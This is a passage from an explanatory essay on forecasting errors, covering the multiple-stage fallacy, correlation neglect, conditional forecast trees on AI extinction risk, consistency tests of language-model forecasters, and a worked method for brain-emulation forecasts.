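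In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75 per cent chance. A 50 per cent chance of passing each of the last two stages would have given him only 25 per cent. Silver later wrote that he and his colleagues had "basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

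Yudkowsky used Silver's estimate as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Each stage that Trump passed was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so it should have raised the estimate of his chance at the next one.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how strong Trump is, and treats the stages like tosses of Laplace's bent coin. Before any results are known, Trump still has a 50 per cent chance at each stage, but every success makes the next more likely.

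| Stages passed | Next stage, if unrelated | Nomination, if unrelated | Next stage, if linked | Nomination, if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6% | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 3.1% | 67% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 6.3% | 75% | 43% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 80% | 57% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 83% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

With the link, the nomination is nine times as likely at the start and 71 per cent likely after four stages. That is close to the markets' figure, though partly by luck, because real stages aren't equally hard. Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 per cent was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable, but objected to how Silver had reached it.

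Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities, which lets anyone make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If a project has 20 steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole project has about a 67 per cent chance. Someone who thinks 98 per cent sounds overconfident and writes 80 per cent for each step will get about 1 per cent.

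People may also overlook other routes to the goal. On the first emulation ladder, for example, a human emulation had an 11.2 per cent chance. If researchers can skip emulating the worm, and the other chances stay the same, the chance rises to 14 per cent.

### When is it right to multiply?

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who had used the worm to judge human emulation. Kaufman had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate how likely cryonics was to work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. In a reply added to Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that each probability already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. He had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called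 it a fallacy.

Kaufman is right about the arithmetic. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. In the linked version of Trump's six stages, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 comes to 1/7, or about 14 per cent. So dividing a forecast into stages is sound if the chance given to each stage is conditional on the earlier successes.

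Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate well. One reader pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival. Someone who pictures today's small industry while estimating the chances of the later steps will set those chances too low, even if they mean them to be conditional.

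Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. He later decided the estimate was too low. Working in stages had made him write down his beliefs about each step, which helped him find an inconsistency in them.

Good forecasters seem to find the method useful. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who recalled that the top forecasters used it "all the time". This is only one person's recollection, but it is some evidence against abandoning the method.

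People may also make the opposite mistake, by failing to multiply the probabilities when the steps are independent. Ten independent steps with a 90 per cent chance each have only a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggested that Yudkowsky's point might help to explain the mistake. If people are used to situations in which early success is a good sign, they may expect the same when it isn't.

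### Counting one signal four times

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice when several pieces of information share a source. They asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate a hidden number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an imperfect estimate of the number. In one round the number was 10, and the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

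One group of participants saw all four estimates. A second group saw the first computer's 12 and then three averages (10.5, 11 and 6), each combining that 12 with one of the other estimates. The participants knew how the averages were made, and had to calculate some in a quiz before they could begin. They could therefore work out the original estimates. For example, an average of 10.5 meant that the other estimate was 9.

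Both groups had the same information, and the best guess for both was the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. A participant in the second group who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88. That method gives the first computer 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent, because its estimate is part of every number.

The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups differed in the expected direction in nine of the ten rounds. In the basic version of the experiment, the second group earned about €2.70 less per person, which is almost half of what participants earned on average for accuracy.

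Most people in the second group corrected for the shared source either almost completely or hardly at all. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68. When they tripled the payments, participants spent longer on the problem, but the median hardly changed, at 0.65. The median fell to 0 when the problem had only two computers and one average.

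Participants could evidently do the arithmetic, but many didn't realise they needed to. When Enke and Zimmermann drew attention to the shared source by showing the same people both versions of the problem, the vast majority gave sensible answers.

News about emulation often has the same structure, because many articles may describe one result. In the running example, success with a worm raises the probability of a human emulation from 13.2 to 22.4 per cent. Someone who read three articles about that worm and counted each as a new success would reach 29.4 per cent, which would be right only if researchers had emulated three different animals.

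### How far people expect to move

Forecasters can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance how much a result would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which earlier events would most change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

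Eight superforecasters then considered the most promising questions for about 20 minutes each. They estimated the probability of each event, P(c), and the probability of extinction if it happened, P(U | c). From these and the forecaster's overall probability of extinction, P(U), McCaslin and colleagues calculated the *value of information*:

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not-c) × D[P(U | not-c), P(U)]

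D measures how far apart two probabilities p and q are:

D[p, q] = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

An event has a high value if it is reasonably likely and its outcome would change the forecast a lot. McCaslin and colleagues divide this value by the highest one possible for that forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. This gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning the event's outcome is expected to remove. In the running example, learning whether the worm emulation succeeds would remove, on average, about 7.5 per cent of the uncertainty about a human emulation.

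The table gives the superforecasters' average answers for five of the events.

| Event | Chance of the event | Extinction becomes this many times as probable | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds poorly (by 2050) | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money (by 2030) | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
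| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (before 2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power (by 2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test (before 2030) | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |

The largest averages are misleading because each depends heavily on one person. For the second event in the table, one superforecaster would raise their forecast from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened, a hundredfold increase, but gave the event only a 0.5 per cent chance. The other superforecasters would hardly change their forecasts on average.

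Most of the expected shifts were modest. In three quarters of the superforecasters' answers to the questions drawn from the interviews, the event would multiply the probability of extinction by at most 1.5. The interviewees expected somewhat larger shifts from events they had chosen themselves, with an average multiplier of 1.89. The worm success in the running example multiplies the probability of a human emulation by 1.7, which the superforecasters would probably consider a large update.

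Their judgements were also unstable. Two months earlier, the same superforecasters had answered most of the questions in about a minute each. For events up to 2030, the correlation between the values of information from the two rounds was only 0.03. The question about deep-learning revenue had a value of zero for every superforecaster in the quick round, but ranked second among the questions for 2030 in the longer round. Some wording had changed between rounds, and people had more time to think in the longer one, but a single set of conditional forecasts is still a rough guide.

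If someone's P(U | c) was above P(U) / P(c), the limit set by Bayes' rule, the survey software asked them to reconsider. But the survey didn't ask for the probability of extinction if the event didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues calculated that figure from the other answers, and some participants might have rejected it if they had seen it.

One of the questions, from the forecasting site Metaculus, was whether brain emulation would be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. The superforecasters' answers implied that learning the answer would remove 0.23 per cent of their uncertainty about extinction. This figure doesn't measure how much one emulation would change the forecast for another.

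Metaculus can collect the missing figures, because it lets people forecast a question twice, once assuming that an event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the extinction question in this way with four of the events from the study. Forecasters could use the same format to estimate the chance of a human emulation by 2100 with and without a worm upload before 2030.

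The most useful pair may depend on what a forecaster doubts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the most informative questions for people worried about AI mostly differed from those for sceptics. Similarly, someone who doubts that function can be inferred from wiring could learn a lot from a worm emulation, whereas someone who doubts that anyone will pay to scan a human brain might learn more from the price of scanning a mouse brain.

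### Do language models give consistent forecasts?

Language models can easily produce conditional forecasts, and researchers can check whether the answers are consistent long before the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts against ten rules, including conservation of expected evidence and the requirement that P(A) × P(B | A) equal P(A and B). They counted answers as a failure if they were at least as inconsistent as giving two rival parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning an election.

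OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the conditional rule in 41 per cent of cases on questions from forecasting sites and in 66 per cent on questions based on news articles. It broke conservation of expected evidence in 47 per cent of cases on the first set of questions and 45 per cent on the second. Models that followed the conditional rule more closely tended to forecast more accurately. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

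Later work found similar problems. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts. They calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against the answers. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least consistent. Even the most consistent model did worse when questions linked two companies' shares or several days. This matters for emulation because P(H | W) also links two events.

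Better calculation solves only part of the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on tasks that included identifying invented proteins from experimental results. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities on the simpler protein tasks and came close on harder ones when they could run code. But those tasks specified how each kind of protein would behave in the experiments, and nobody can give a model the equivalent figures for worm and human brains.

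An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns 40 per cent to one event and 50 per cent to another that can't happen without the first. Changing both to 45 per cent would make them consistent, but might make the better forecast less accurate. The paper recommends comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each number before changing either.

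Consistent forecasts can also be useless. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question satisfies conservation of expected evidence.

### Writing the numbers down first

A forecaster can apply the same checks to a worm and a human emulation with four numbers and a few minutes of arithmetic.

1. Define W and H precisely, including a deadline for each and the test that a model must pass to count as an emulation.
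2. Before the result is known, write down P(W), P(H), P(H | W) and P(H | not-W). For the last two, imagine in detail how the success or failure came about.
3. Calculate P(W) × P(H | W) + P(not-W) × P(H | not-W), and compare it with P(H).
4. If they differ, review the reasons for all four numbers and change the least well supported.
5. When the result arrives, move to the number written down for it, and don't move again for further reports of the same result.

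Suppose someone puts the chance of success at 40 per cent for the worm and 10 per cent for the human, and expects to change the human estimate to 30 per cent if the worm succeeds and 8 per cent if it fails. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the chance of each worm result, is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 8 = 16.8 per cent, but it should equal the original 10 per cent.

They could raise P(H) to 16.8 per cent, or they could keep P(H) at 10 per cent and lower P(H | W) to 13 per cent, if they are sure of the other two numbers. But they can't keep 40, 10 and 30 per cent together, because with the first two, P(H | W) can be at most 25 per cent.

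The result may also come with information the forecaster didn't foresee. If the forecaster's likelihood ratio assumed a model built from standard values, but the team had to measure every worm neuron individually, that ratio no longer applies. The forecaster should then estimate a new ratio for that kind of success and note why it differs from the original.
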